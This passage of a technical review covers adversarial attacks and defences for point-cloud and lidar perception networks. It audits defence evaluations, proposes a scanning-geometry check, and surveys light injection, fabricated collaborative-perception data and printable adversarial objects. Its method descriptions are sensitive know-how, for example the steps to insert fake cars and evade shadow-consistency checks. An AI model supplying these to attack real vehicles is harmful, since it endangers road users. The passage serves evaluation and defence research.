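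On ModelNet40, accuracy after cleaning ranged from 66.49% to 89.81% across four networks and five attacks, and accuracy on unattacked clouds fell by only about 1%. *PWAVEP* describes its attacker as the most threatening kind, with full access to the classifier and the dataset, but the attacker has no access to the purifier. Once the neighbour lists and the ranking are fixed, every remaining step of the purifier multiplies the coordinates by a fixed matrix, so the procedure that broke DUP-Net should work against it with little change. An attacker could also avoid the high frequencies that the purifier suppresses. HiT-ADV, whose deformations are smooth, was the hardest of the five attacks to defend against on three of the four networks. The tests leave out AOF, which is designed to concentrate on low frequencies.

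*APC*, from April 2026, trains a small network to undo attacks. For each point, the network takes the neighbours and the overall shape as input and outputs a shift in the point's coordinates. It learns from pairs of clean and attacked clouds, made with Tsai and colleagues' attack, HiT-ADV and saliency-based point deletion. Here too, outlier removal runs before the network. The network has 0.2 million parameters and takes 0.002 seconds per cloud.

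Over eleven attacks on ModelNet40, accuracy averaged 84.7% for PointNet, 84.9% for PointNet++ and 83.4% for DGCNN. The PointNet result does not depend on the three attacks used in training, since the other eight average 85.3%. A module trained on only one attack reached 86.2% against that attack but 74.8% against the rest, so what it learns does depend on the attacks used to train it. An attack through the module itself would also be new to it, and the main experiments include none. *APC* nevertheless calls its untargeted white-box setting the "upper bound of attack strength". The module is an ordinary differentiable network, so it would be easy to test the true upper bound by attacking through it.

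*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* adapts a large pre-trained model that represents point clouds, pictures and text in one feature space. It learns 13 small vectors, called prompts, ten for the point encoder and three for the text encoder, and keeps the rest of the model frozen. Three teachers guide the prompts during training: an image encoder that reads depth pictures of the object, a text encoder and a stronger 3D model. The method uses depth pictures because shifts of the points tend to lose their effect when the cloud is rendered as a picture. The teachers are used only in training, so the defence adds no computation at inference.

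Clean accuracy on ModelNet40 rose from 70.99% to 90.52%, and average accuracy under eight white-box attacks rose from 21.10% to 72.58%. Part of the gain under attack comes from the classifier being better overall. This defence is part of the model, so an ordinary white-box attack on the finished model already targets it, provided the attack works properly.

The same holds for the manifold-aligned regularisation of Alonso and colleagues, the training method described earlier that gives the network curvature and density as extra inputs. The attacker's gradient must also pass through the calculation of those inputs. A test that keeps them fixed while the points move uses a weaker attack than it appears to.

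### Signs that a robustness figure is too high

Adaptive attacks take work, and a reader often has only the published tables. Several patterns in those tables are warnings.

If accuracy levels off above zero as the perturbation limit grows, the attack is probably stuck, because every classifier must fail once the limit is large enough. When Sun and colleagues attacked only the classification loss of GvG-PointNet++, doubling the L2 limit from 0.16 to 0.32 lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, to 15.4%. With a better loss, the attack lowered accuracy to 2.1% at the same limit. *3D-ANC* and *PWAVEP* report each attack at a single setting, so readers cannot check their tables for a plateau.

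A second warning sign is that the attack hardly lowers the undefended model's accuracy. Undefended PointNet kept 64.4% accuracy under the shifting attack in *3D-ANC*, though Xiang and colleagues had succeeded with that attack in every attempt. Undefended PointNet++ kept 84.4% under the addition attack in *APC* and 80.9% under the shifting attack. The defended network's high accuracy in those tests is therefore weak evidence for the defence. In the prompt-distillation tests, PGD lowered the undefended model's accuracy only from 70.99% to 63.82%.

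A white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a transferred one, because an attacker who has the weights can also use the transferred cloud. With prompt distillation, accuracy on ModelNet40 was 40.0% under white-box AdvPC and 26.4% under transferred AdvPC. For AOF, it was 54.9% under the white-box attack and 36.2% under the transferred one. Unless the two tests used different perturbation budgets, the white-box accuracies are too high by at least 13.6 points for AdvPC and 18.7 points for AOF.

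The simplest filter's results in the same table are also worth checking. In *APC*, outlier removal alone kept PointNet's accuracy above 80% under five of the eleven attacks, including PGD. DUP-Net scored 84.5% against that PGD attack, but only 0.8% against the PGD attack of Sun and colleagues, at a limit of 0.05, on the same classifier and dataset. Any defence that begins with outlier removal will also do well against the attacks that this filter handles easily, and each one included raises the defence's average.

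Average accuracy over several attacks is a poor summary of a defence, since an attacker needs only one attack that works. PCT defended with 3D-ANC averages 77.3% accuracy over the five standard attacks, but its accuracy is 24.6% under the shape-invariant attack of Huang and colleagues. The fairest single number would be the share of point clouds that the network classifies correctly under every attack in the test.

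| Defence | Average accuracy, ModelNet40 | Lowest under one attack | Attack designed against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *3D-ANC* | 77.3–80.9% (five attacks), 54.8–63.6% (four others) | 24.6% | no |
| *PWAVEP* | 76.6–85.9% | 66.5% | no |
| *APC* | 83.4–84.9% | 75.4% | none in the main experiments |
| *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* | 72.6% white-box, 65.7% transferred | 26.4% | none in the main experiments |

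The ranges cover the networks that each paper tested. Adaptive attacks could easily change the order of the rows in such a table, as DUP-Net's fall from 84.5% suggests.

### Whether such attackers are realistic

Defenders can reasonably reply that few real attackers know the weights, the filter and its settings. Ji and colleagues made a version of this argument for benchmarking transferred attacks. Results on DUP-Net give it some support, since an attacker who knew about the upsampler and the classifier, but not the filter, still left the system with 74.7% accuracy. Keeping that one simple component secret preserved almost 75 points, and a company that keeps its pipeline private gets some of that benefit. A filter that deletes stray returns is also useful on noisy scans that nobody has attacked.

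Keeping a defence secret helps only until attackers work it out, and the details are easy to find or guess. DUP-Net and 3D-ANC both use the published default settings for outlier removal, k = 2 and α = 1.1. The code for APC, PWAVEP and prompt distillation is public. An attacker who guesses that a filter is present can include one in the substitute network with almost no effort, even without knowing the exact settings.

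An attacker using the label-only query attack of 2024 doesn't need to guess the defence, because the labels come from the deployed system and already reflect any cleaning. The query counts given earlier were for undefended networks, and a defence may well raise them. Of the four input defences, random subsampling would cause this attacker the most trouble. The same cloud can receive different labels on different queries, so the attacker would have to repeat each query to learn which side of the decision boundary the cloud is on.

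## Checking a perturbed cloud against lidar scanning geometry

A perturbed point cloud can beat every defence in a test even if no lidar could have produced it. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) was early to point out that a lidar's lasers fire at fixed angles, which makes some perturbed clouds impossible as scans. This doesn't limit an attacker who edits a recorded file, since they can write any coordinates, but an attacker at the roadside can only change what the sensor measures. A claim that an attack threatens real vehicles therefore needs a check against the scanning geometry.

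### What a scan can contain

A scanner locates each point by its range (the distance from the scanner), its azimuth (the horizontal angle) and its elevation (the vertical angle). A spinning lidar restricts the result in six ways:

- Elevation: each laser points at a fixed vertical angle. Yang and colleagues describe the Velodyne HDL-64E, the scanner behind the KITTI data, as having 64 lasers between −24.8° and 2°. The upper 32 are 1/3° apart and the lower 32 are 1/2° apart.
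- Azimuth: the lasers fire at small, regular steps as the scanner turns. In Waymo's data the step is 0.136°, according to Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, a benchmark of simulated sensor attacks. With 64 lasers, that makes about 170,000 rays per turn.
- Returns: each ray normally produces one point. Some scanners also keep a second echo, for example when part of a pulse clips an edge and the rest travels on.
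- Range noise: measured distances are typically off by a few centimetres.
- Shadow: a solid surface blocks everything behind it. A car 1.8 m wide at 10 m leaves a gap 7.2 m wide at 40 m.
- Density: the number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance. With lasers 0.4° apart and Waymo's azimuth step, the back of a car returns about 1,600 points at 10 m, 400 at 20 m and 45 at 60 m.

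### A 5 cm shift at 20 m

If neighbouring lasers are 0.4° apart, the lines they draw on a wall 20 m away are 20 × tan 0.4° = 0.14 m apart. A point that moves 5 cm up the wall ends up about a third of the way to the next line, where no laser points. A point that moves 5 cm towards the scanner stays on its ray, and the scanner would record a point there if a surface stood 5 cm in front of the wall.

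For the table, each edited point is moved to its nearest ray, and only the point closest to the sensor is kept on each ray. Neighboring rays are 0.136° apart in azimuth, which is 4.7 cm at this distance.

| Edit | Change of direction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm up | 0.14° | Nothing, because the point goes back to its old ray |
| 10 cm up | 0.29° | The point joins the next line, which already has a return there, so the wall loses a point |
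| 5 cm to the left | 0.14° | The point joins the next column, and again the wall loses a point |
| 5 cm towards the scanner | none | The whole change |
| 5 cm in all three directions | 0.14° up and 0.14° left | A point 5 cm in front of the wall, one column over, and a hole on the old ray |

In coordinates centred on the scanner, a point with range r, azimuth θ and elevation φ lies at

x = r cos φ cos θ, y = r cos φ sin θ, z = r sin φ.

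The scanner sets the angles θ and φ, so an attacker who keeps a point on its ray can change only the range r. In a white-box attack, the slope of the loss along the ray is g · u, where g is the point's gradient and u is the unit vector from the scanner to the point. If g is (3, 4, 12) and the ray runs along x, the slope is 3, while the full gradient has length 13. Projecting a shift onto the ray keeps a third of its squared length on average over all directions, so an unconstrained shift of 10 cm typically leaves about 6 cm along the ray.

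Tangent-plane shifts do worse on any surface that faces the scanner, because there the surface normal and the ray coincide. With the same gradient, the shape-invariant attack of Huang and colleagues would keep (0, 4, 12), the two components that the scanner rules out, and discard the 3 along the ray. These shifts do better on surfaces seen at a shallow angle. If a scanner 1.8 m above the road records a road point 20 m ahead, and an attacker slides that point 5 cm directly away from the car, nearly all of the movement runs along the ray. Snapping the point back to its ray leaves it about 4 mm below the road, well within the range noise.

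### The check

A tester can apply these limits to any altered scan:

1. Find the scanner's position, laser elevations, azimuth step and range limits, and whether it keeps one return per ray or two.
2. Convert every point to r = √(x² + y² + z²), θ = atan2(y, x) and φ = arcsin(z/r).
3. Move each point to the nearest ray without changing its range, and record how far the altered points had to move.
4. Keep the closest point on each ray and delete the others, which removes both duplicates and points in shadow.
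5. Delete points outside the range limits, and add random range errors of the size the scanner makes.
6. Convert back to x, y and z and run the model again, with several draws of the noise.
7. Put the unaltered scan through the same steps.

The last step is necessary because snapping alone can change the model's output. Snapping to a 0.136° grid can move a point 20 m away sideways by up to 2.4 cm. If a detector finds 92 of 100 cars in the snapped clean scans and 70 in the snapped perturbed scans, the attack accounts for about 22 of the 30 misses.

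Published clouds seldom lie exactly on a grid. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (*A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection*, 2025) found horizontal lines missing when they converted KITTI clouds to range images, and had to repair them. Many datasets also correct each scan for the movement of the vehicle. At 54 km/h, a scanner that turns ten times a second travels 1.5 m per turn, so after correction the rays no longer start from a single position. The check works best on the original ranges and firing directions, where a dataset provides them.

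*ATLAS*, by Zhang, Panse and colleagues, checks fake points against the scanning geometry by sorting them and the real points into 2,651 azimuth bins and 64 laser elevations. The method discards a fake point that is the farthest on its ray. When a fake point is the nearest, the method deletes the real returns behind it, except in 1% of cases, where it keeps the nearest real return as a second echo.

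ModelNet40 clouds cannot be checked this way because they have no scanner position and cover every side of the object. If a tester placed one in front of an imaginary scanner, its points would fall between the rays, and the cloud has no surface for the rays to hit.

If an attack's success rate drops sharply after its points are snapped to the lidar's rays, the perturbed cloud does not work as a scan the sensor could produce. But the network may still be vulnerable to existing attacks that keep points on the rays from the start.

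### Attacks that stay on their rays

Because a range image stores one distance per direction, any change to its values gives a cloud that passes the snapping step. This applies to the segmentation attacks in *LiDAR-SHIELD* and to the scenes that *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* generates from scratch, but not to attacks such as the one in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. That attack limits the total L2 size of the shifts, so points can leave their rays.

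*Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* comes closest to measuring how much lidar's ray geometry weakens an attack. The network LENet scored an IoU of 0.527 on clean scans, 0.444 after an attack that moved points in 3D and then projected them onto the range image, and 0.365 after an attack on the distances alone. The distance attack cannot be stronger in general, because an attacker who can move points in 3D can also change only their distances. The rounding described earlier probably weakened the 3D attack. The comparison lacks a score for the 3D attack before projection, because LENet takes only range images as input.

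Passing the snapping step also doesn't show that a change is small. The rule printed in the same paper limits the change to each pixel separately, to 3, 6 or 9. If the images store metres, a limit of 6 lets a point move farther than the length of a car, although the actual changes may be much smaller. The paper's defence relies on neighbouring rays usually measuring similar distances. It recovered between 57% and 59% of the lost IoU, slightly less than the "over 60%" claimed in the text. An attack that changes every ray independently therefore leaves a jagged surface that a filter can partly smooth, though the attacker in this test had optimised only against the segmentation network.

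Yang and colleagues add points above car roofs and let them move only in range. They also keep the points within 10° of azimuth, because a roadside attacker cannot reach the whole scan. The success rates given earlier were measured under these constraints, but Yang and colleagues ran no unconstrained version for comparison.

Two details of their attack need checking. The printed algorithm appends the new points to the scan without deleting the returns that already lie on the same rays, such as those from a building behind the car. There may also be too few rays for the new points, which go into a space 3.6 m wide and 1 m high. At 40 m, with lasers 1/3° apart and an azimuth step as fine as Waymo's, only about 180 rays cross that space, so the 200 points of their largest attack cannot each have a separate ray.

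*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* removes points or shifts them along their rays, so its clouds pass the snapping step. The paper also calls the saliency maps that guide the attack physically aware, which is less accurate, because You and colleagues make the maps by sliding each object's points towards a corner of the surrounding region, which takes them off their rays. The maps only determine which wedges to attack, so the points in the final clouds stay on their rays.

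Zheng, Liu and colleagues used water mist and smoke, which add scattered mid-air points to a lidar scan without any editing of the data. They recorded both with a 32-laser scanner, trained a generator to imitate them, and merged the generated points into KITTI and nuScenes scans through a range image, keeping only the closest point per pixel. Across twelve detector configurations, the detectors missed cars in 76% to 95% of cases. Because the mist added to these recorded scans was simulated, the result still needs to be tested by running a detector on a car surrounded by real mist.

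### Correct rays, impossible objects

Snapping treats rays one at a time, so it misses objects that no set of rays could have produced together. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) showed that 60 injected points can make detectors report a car 5 to 8 m ahead, where a real one returns about 2,000. A real car can return only 60 points if another vehicle hides most of it, but the detectors had not learned that a nearby car returns so few only when something is in front of it. The attack used point patterns taken from such hidden cars and succeeded about 80% of the time on three kinds of detector, without access to their weights.

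The CARLO defence tests whether each detected box is consistent with the shadows. It measures how much of the box the scanner's rays passed through, and where the points in that direction lie relative to the box. It cut the attack's success rate to 5.5%. A network that processes the view from the scanner before the 3D shape cut it to 2.3%. An auditor can run the same test on any added cluster by comparing its number of points with the number expected at that distance, and by checking what blocked the missing rays.

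Tests for missing objects are harder to build because real scans are full of gaps. You et al. reimplemented a published method that looks for shadows without an object and ran it on 7,481 unaltered KITTI scenes. The method raised a false alarm in 61% of them, mostly where the background was naturally sparse.

### Which attacker could make which edit

| Edit | Edits the data | Injects light | Places an object |
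|---|---|---|---|
| Free shift | Possible, but snapping removes or exposes most of it | No | No |
| Tangent-plane shift | Possible, but on surfaces facing the scanner nothing useful survives snapping | No | No, since a new scan samples the surface along the same rays as before |
| Shift along the ray | Yes | Roughly, for many neighbouring rays at once | Only towards the scanner, by putting a surface in front |
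| Scattered additions | Yes, on rays with no nearer return | Yes, within a sector and on scanners with a predictable firing pattern | Only as mist, smoke or something similar |
| Clusters | Yes, if density and shadow fit | Yes, with the same limits | Yes |
| Deletion | Yes, but it leaves a hole | Whole sectors, not chosen points | Only behind the object |

By this measure, most of the attacks on single objects described earlier are available only to someone who can edit the data. These include the most common kinds, free and tangent-plane shifts.

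### Editing recorded or shared data

An attacker who edits data needs access to a file, a network link or the sensor's own software. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) studies attackers who use modulated signals to remotely activate malware inside a lidar. Earlier attackers worked from outside the sensor and had to keep interacting with it, but malware can continue altering data on its own. The scanning geometry constrains an attacker with this kind of access only if someone checks the data against it.

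If an attacker deletes a car from a scan, a hole remains where the real car blocked the road behind it. Lee, Bae and colleagues propose filling the hole with plausible background points in their December 2025 poster, *A Realistic Multi-Modal Attack for LiDAR Systems*. They say current attacks often ignore the sensor's vertical resolution and range, but they report no measurements of their own method.

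Vehicles that share sensor data to see around obstacles give this attacker a route into other cars. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, studied an attacker who controls one participating vehicle and sends the others a fabricated cloud. To insert a fake car, the attack works as follows:

1. Place a 3D model of a car at the chosen position.
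2. Trace the rays of the attacker's own lidar through the model, and record every surface that each ray crosses, including the far side.
3. Choose one crossing per ray at random, favouring those near the honest vehicles, and let it replace the ray's original point.

To remove a real car, the attacker uses an optimised shape instead of the car model. In 300 simulated scenarios for each goal, insertion succeeded in 86.0% and removal in 87.3%. The criterion for insertion was lenient, because any overlap between the reported box and the target position counted as a success.

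The ablation compares versions of the attack that obey the scanner's geometry with one that does not. A standard version, in which each ray stops at the first surface, inserted cars in roughly 72% of cases, about 14 percentage points less often than the final method. A physically impossible version, with points as dense as if several scanners had stood close to the car, reached about 90%. Requiring correct ray directions and one point per ray therefore lowered the success rate by only about 4 points. The removal figures are inconsistent, because the text puts the standard version at 17% and the final method 50 points above it, which gives 67% instead of the reported 87.3%.

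Zhang, Jin and colleagues state that their final method preserves the lidar's physical laws. It keeps every point on a ray, but many rays pass through the near side of a solid car and stop inside or beyond it. CARLO detected 77.7% of these clouds with 3.9% false alarms. When the attacker let fewer than 30% of the points penetrate a surface, detection fell to 63.8%, false alarms rose to 14.7% and the attack's success rate fell by 5.6 percentage points. When no ray could penetrate, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Following all the lidar's physical laws thus lowers the attacker's success rate by about 14 percentage points, and no check of that single cloud will then detect the attack.

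The attack also worked better when the attacker's vehicle was close to the target, because more of its rays reached that position. In a test with three real vehicles, the fake car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and the driving software Baidu Apollo stopped to give way. In another scenario, the attack hid a moving car for 45 frames and failed in the last five, when the target was farther away.

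Zhang, Jin and colleagues propose a defence in which each vehicle broadcasts a map of occupied and free areas, and a car reported in an area that another vehicle sees as free raises an alarm. They report in the abstract that this detects 91.5% of attacks with 3% false alarms, but their results table gives detection rates of 81% to 84% for their own attacks. The defence works only in areas that at least one honest vehicle can see. In their data, these areas made up 95.6% of the space within 30 m of the victim.

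Two recent papers assume that vehicles will exchange the intermediate features of a network rather than raw clouds. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, call the bandwidth for raw clouds impractical, and *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) excludes them for a similar reason. Features do not lie along lidar rays, so a receiver cannot snap them to the rays. Zhang, Zhang and Mao change about 50 of 140,000 locations in a feature map to make a nearby car appear about half a metre from its true position. The attack succeeded in 75% to 94% of single frames, and existing defences detected fewer than 13% of attacks. The map comparison above ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 m², and shifting a car sideways or forwards by half a metre creates a smaller conflict. Repeated over many frames, these small errors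 made a simulated car brake without cause in 75% of scenarios.

### Injecting light

An attacker with a light source can make a scanner register echoes that did not come from its own pulses. Published estimates of how many points this can add have grown quickly. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) put the number of fake points an attacker could reliably add at 60. A year later, Sun, Cao and colleagues could place 200 within 10° of azimuth. *ATLAS* cites a later attack that added 4,200, more than the 2,000 points of a real car at close range, so counting points is no longer enough to detect the fake.

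This attacker cannot target individual points. You et al. cite measured errors of about 10 cm within a frame and 35 cm between frames. At 5 to 8 m, 10 cm corresponds to about 1°, or five to eight columns of a scanner like Waymo's. An attack that depends on moving 36 particular points, or on deleting the 200 with the highest saliency scores, is therefore not feasible. Attacks on whole wedges tolerate the error. In simulation, the frustum attack still hid over 94% of cars with errors of that size. That is unsurprising if the test used 30 wedges of 1°, as the paper's other sensitivity tests did, because a car at that distance covers only 13° to 20°. Choosing wedges by saliency mattered more when the attacker could remove fewer points. At 50 km/h, with only three wedges per pedestrian, it hid 92.7% of pedestrians, compared with 67.4% without saliency.

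Attacks that use light to delete points act on sectors of the scan. *ATLAS* takes its removal rates from an earlier experiment on real sensors, in which 97% to 100% of the points vanished in sectors 10° to 40° wide, and 90% in sectors of 50° and 60°. At 20 m, a 10° sector is 3.5 m wide, enough to remove a car seen from behind. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), flooding the receiver masks the true echo, so the point is lost, whereas *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the flooded scan as nearly random noise. A benchmark that only deletes points, as *ATLAS* does, may therefore miss part of what a detector would face.

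*ATLAS* tested nine detectors on more than 460,000 scans. Detectors that better resisted removal tended to be more easily fooled by fake cars, with a squared correlation of 0.87 between the two rankings. Zhang, Panse and colleagues attribute this to a common training method that pastes recorded objects into other scenes. Pasted objects can easily fail to match the scene's shadows, which may teach a detector not to expect shadows.

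Results also depend on the scanner. Sun, Cao and colleagues experimented on a Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016, which fires on a predictable schedule. Guesmi and Shafique list random pulse timing for five of the six newer models in their comparison and for none of the three older ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) adds fake points to mislead a vehicle about its own position. The attack requires knowledge of the scan pattern and may work less well on scanners with random timing or signed pulses. These protections do less against deletion, because an attacker can mask an echo without imitating it. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* reports that adaptive versions of the flooding attack still work on scanners with timing fingerprints. An audit of a light-injection claim should therefore name the scanner and its protections, and treat additions and deletions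 separately.

### Placing an object

A real object automatically satisfies the scanning constraints because its returns lie on the scanner's rays, their density suits its distance, and it casts a shadow. *OBJVanish* (2025) argues that objects are more practical for an attacker than light injection or edits to recorded points, because they require neither the vehicle's data nor equipment aimed at its sensor. However, an object can change the cloud only through its surface, so it can add a cluster and hide whatever stands behind it, but it cannot delete single points from a car in plain view. A study that computes such an object should obtain its cloud by tracing the scanner's rays to the surface, as *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* does for a shape that sits on a car's roof.

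The placed object can also make a defence penalise honest vehicles. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, the attacker places an object that looks different from the victim's position than from those of other vehicles. A consistency check then attributes the disagreement to the victim and discounts its data. The victim's points are genuine measurements, so they would pass every step of the scanning-geometry check above.

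Ray tracing predicts where an object's points will lie but not how strong each echo will be. KITTI and nuScenes store intensity as a fourth value for every point, and many detectors use it. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) points out that intensity values vary considerably between sensors and that existing work focuses on geometry. A simulated object with the right shape but arbitrary intensities can therefore succeed or fail because of those intensities rather than its shape.

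## Rebuilding a perturbed cloud as a solid object and scanning it

To use a perturbed point cloud against a real sensor, an attacker has to reconstruct a surface from the points, fabricate the object and scan it. The scan samples the surface at new points, so the network doesn't receive the exact points the attacker chose. Attackers can skip the reconstruction by designing a solid object from the start. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed one to go on a car's roof, and *OBJVanish* generates pedestrians with props that hide them from detectors.

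Printing and scanning take time, so most studies instead reconstruct the surface on a computer, sample new points from it and classify those. This resampling test includes the losses from reconstruction and from new sample positions, but not those from the printer or the scanner.

### Where the effect disappears

Reconstruction tends to smooth out roughness. As a simple model, suppose it replaces each point's height with the average height of the point and its two neighbours. If a point rises by 0.01 and both neighbours sink by 0.01, the average change is −0.0033, so the point's rise becomes a smaller drop. If all three rise by 0.01, the point keeps its full rise. Real reconstruction can also add errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, show perturbations that look small in the cloud but produce heavy noise on the reconstructed surface.

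A 3D printer needs a closed surface that does not intersect itself, and its resolution is limited. Most shifts in Xiang and colleagues' attack were below 0.005. On a print 15 cm long, that is less than 0.4 mm, roughly the width of the line of plastic a common desktop printer lays down.

Scanning then discards the attacker's choice of sample positions, the only thing a pure resampling attack changes. A scanner also misses hidden surfaces, such as the inside of a cup, and may record the object in a different pose from the one the attacker assumed.

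### The neighbour-distance attack

Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, designed their attack on PointNet++ to produce printable objects. It minimises

f(x′) + 5 · D_C(x′, x) + 3 · D_K(x′),

where f is a margin loss that keeps falling until the target class leads by 15 in raw score, and D_C is the one-way squared Chamfer distance. The neighbour-distance term, D_K, computes each point's average squared distance to its nearest neighbours and penalises the points for which this average exceeds a threshold. The paper gives the threshold as 1.1 standard deviations of these averages. On an evenly spaced cloud, that would penalise nearly every point, so the code probably adds the mean, as outlier removal does.

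Three further rules prepare the cloud for reconstruction:

- No point may move more than 0.1.
- If a shift points into the object, the attack cancels it or keeps only the sideways part. With the outward normal along z, a shift of (0.03, 0, −0.04) becomes either zero or (0.03, 0, 0).
- Each optimisation step uses a new random subset of the points, so that the attack does not depend on any particular subset.

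Tsai and colleagues attacked 20 objects from each of six classes, reconstructed the surfaces and sampled them either at the positions nearest to the perturbed points or at random positions. The table shows the success rates for both methods, averaged over the six classes.

| Goal | Points per cloud | Perturbed cloud | Surface, nearest positions | Surface, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 1,024 | 99.9% | 95.3% | 50.2% |
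| Second most likely label | 1,024 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 46.8% |
| Random target label | 1,024 | 71.7% | 60.8% | 6.8% |
| Any wrong label | 2,048 | 99.7% | 82.0% | 30.8% |
| Second most likely label | 2,048 | 95.7% | 76.2% | 24.3% |
| Random target label | 2,048 | 66.3% | 38.6% | 1.9% |

The last two columns use the same surfaces, so the gap between them comes only from where the samples fall. With 1,024 points, reconstruction reduced attack success by 5 to 11 percentage points, and random sampling reduced it by another 45 to 54. Much of the attack's effect therefore depended on how the points were arranged on the surface. Tsai and colleagues similarly conclude that the attack may depend on particular regions or on uneven spacing.

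A scanner has no record of the perturbed points, so sampling at random positions is the more realistic test. However, Tsai and colleagues compare their attack with earlier ones using the success rate for the positions nearest the perturbed points, 60.8% to 95.3%. The 6.8% in the table is close to the 6.2% that Wen and colleagues measured for the same attack on PointNet++, although they used a different reconstruction method and all 40 classes.

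The loss in attack success also depends on the object. With random positions, and with any wrong label counted as a success, attacks still succeeded 92.5% of the time on bottles but only 15.6% of the time on monitors. Bottles may be easy to confuse with a similar class such as vases, since no attack on a bottle with a random target class succeeded in the same test.

Pose also affects whether the attack succeeds. PointNet++ can classify a cloud at several rotations and combine the answers. With ten rotations, the attack's success rate on clouds sampled at the nearest positions fell from 95.3% to 86.5% when any wrong label counted, and from 60.8% to 29.8% when the target label was chosen at random.

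Tsai and colleagues then printed and scanned ten objects, and seven still fooled the network. The failures were mostly complex shapes, for which the scanner lost most of the points, and objects with inner surfaces, such as bowls and cups. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of about 35% to 93%, and the paper gives no rule for choosing the ten objects.

### Optimising the mesh

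A mesh describes a surface as triangles joined at their corners, or vertices. Zhang and colleagues' Mesh Attack moves the vertices and samples the point cloud from the resulting surface during the optimisation. The surface therefore does not need to be reconstructed afterwards, and the attack cannot succeed by rearranging the samples alone.

The method must pass the gradient from the sampled points to the vertices. Any point in a triangle is a weighted average of the three vertices, with weights that add up to 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, moving the first vertex by 0.02 moves the point by 0.01, so the vertex receives half of the point's gradient.

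Three penalties keep the mesh printable. The first is the two-way Chamfer distance. The second, the Laplacian loss, discourages spikes by penalising the distance between each vertex and the average of its neighbours. The third is called "edge length loss", but its published formula contains no lengths. It penalises folding by summing (cos θ + 1)² over all edges, where θ is the angle between the two triangles that meet at an edge. A flat join (θ = 180°) adds 0 to the sum, and a right-angled fold adds 1.

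A solid object seems to need much larger changes than a cloud does. The table gives attack success on PointNet for different limits on how far a vertex may move.

| Limit per vertex | On a 30 cm bottle | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 mm | 5.5% |
| 0.04 | 6 mm | 23.8% |
| 0.06 | 9 mm | 54.4% |
| 0.08 | 12 mm | 74.1% |
| 0.10 | 15 mm | 85.4% |

The shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues always fooled PointNet, although few points moved more than 0.03. The smoothness penalties may explain part of the gap, but an attacker who wants a printable object has to accept some limits of this kind.

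The attack also succeeded more often on coarser meshes, with a success rate of 96.3% at 2,000 triangles and 46.7% at 32,000. The rate was 85.4% on closed meshes and 57.2% on the original ModelNet40 meshes, many of which have gaps or other defects. Zhang and colleagues used closed meshes with 2,000 triangles in their main tests.

Because every sample lies on a surface, few points are outliers. After outlier removal, PointNet classified 5.7% of the Mesh Attack clouds correctly, compared with 82.8% of the clouds from Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack. IF-Defense raised accuracy on Mesh Attack clouds to 65.6%.

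The altered meshes also transferred to MeshNet, a classifier that takes meshes as input. Its accuracy fell from 91.9% to between 25.5% and 30.9%, a much larger drop than most point attacks cause on a different network. The test has no control with random deformations of the same size, so the drop could reflect either a weakness the networks share or a general sensitivity to deformed meshes.

### The epsilon-isometric attack

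An isometric change preserves the length of every line drawn on a surface, as rolling up a sheet of paper does. In *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022), Miao, Dong and colleagues proposed that an altered object looks natural if its surface is nearly isometric to the original. They call two surfaces ε-isometric if lengths change by a factor between 1 − nε and 1 + nε, for some constant n.

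Lengths are hard to optimise directly, so the attack controls Gaussian curvature instead. At a mesh vertex it is

K = (2π − Σθᵢ) / A,

where the θᵢ are the angles of the triangles that meet at the vertex and A is the area around it. On a flat patch the angles add up to 360° and K is 0. At the corner of a cube they add up to 270°, so 90° is missing and K is positive. The attack penalises the squared change in K, averaged over the vertices, and adds a Laplacian loss and an edge-length loss.

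Miao and colleagues state a theorem that if K changes by less than ε everywhere, the surfaces are ε-isometric, but this guarantees little. For example, stretching only the middle of a box keeps its faces flat and its corners unchanged, so K stays the same everywhere, but lines along the middle become longer. The theorem therefore fails for a fixed n and a small enough ε. The definition avoids this only by allowing n to be as large as necessary, which makes it very weak. The curvature penalty can still discourage dents and spikes, but the other two terms must prevent stretching.

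The attack also has to work in any pose. An older method, expectation over transformation, lowers the average loss over random rotations and other changes. An attack can do well on this average and still fail at a few angles. The method of Miao and colleagues, maxima over transformation, searches for those angles:

1. Use the losses measured so far to predict which rotations are likely to defeat the attack, and start from a promising one. This step uses Bayesian optimisation, which balances likely candidates against unexplored ones.
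2. Adjust the rotation along the gradient until it does as much harm to the attack as possible.
3. Repeat this to collect a varied set of bad rotations.
4. Change the mesh to lower the average loss over that set, then search again.

The table compares attack success with random target labels in the resampling test. Zhang et al. and Miao et al. both took the figures in the first two rows from Wen et al.

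| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour-distance attack | 14.8% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| GeoA³, version that deforms the surface | 19.7% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
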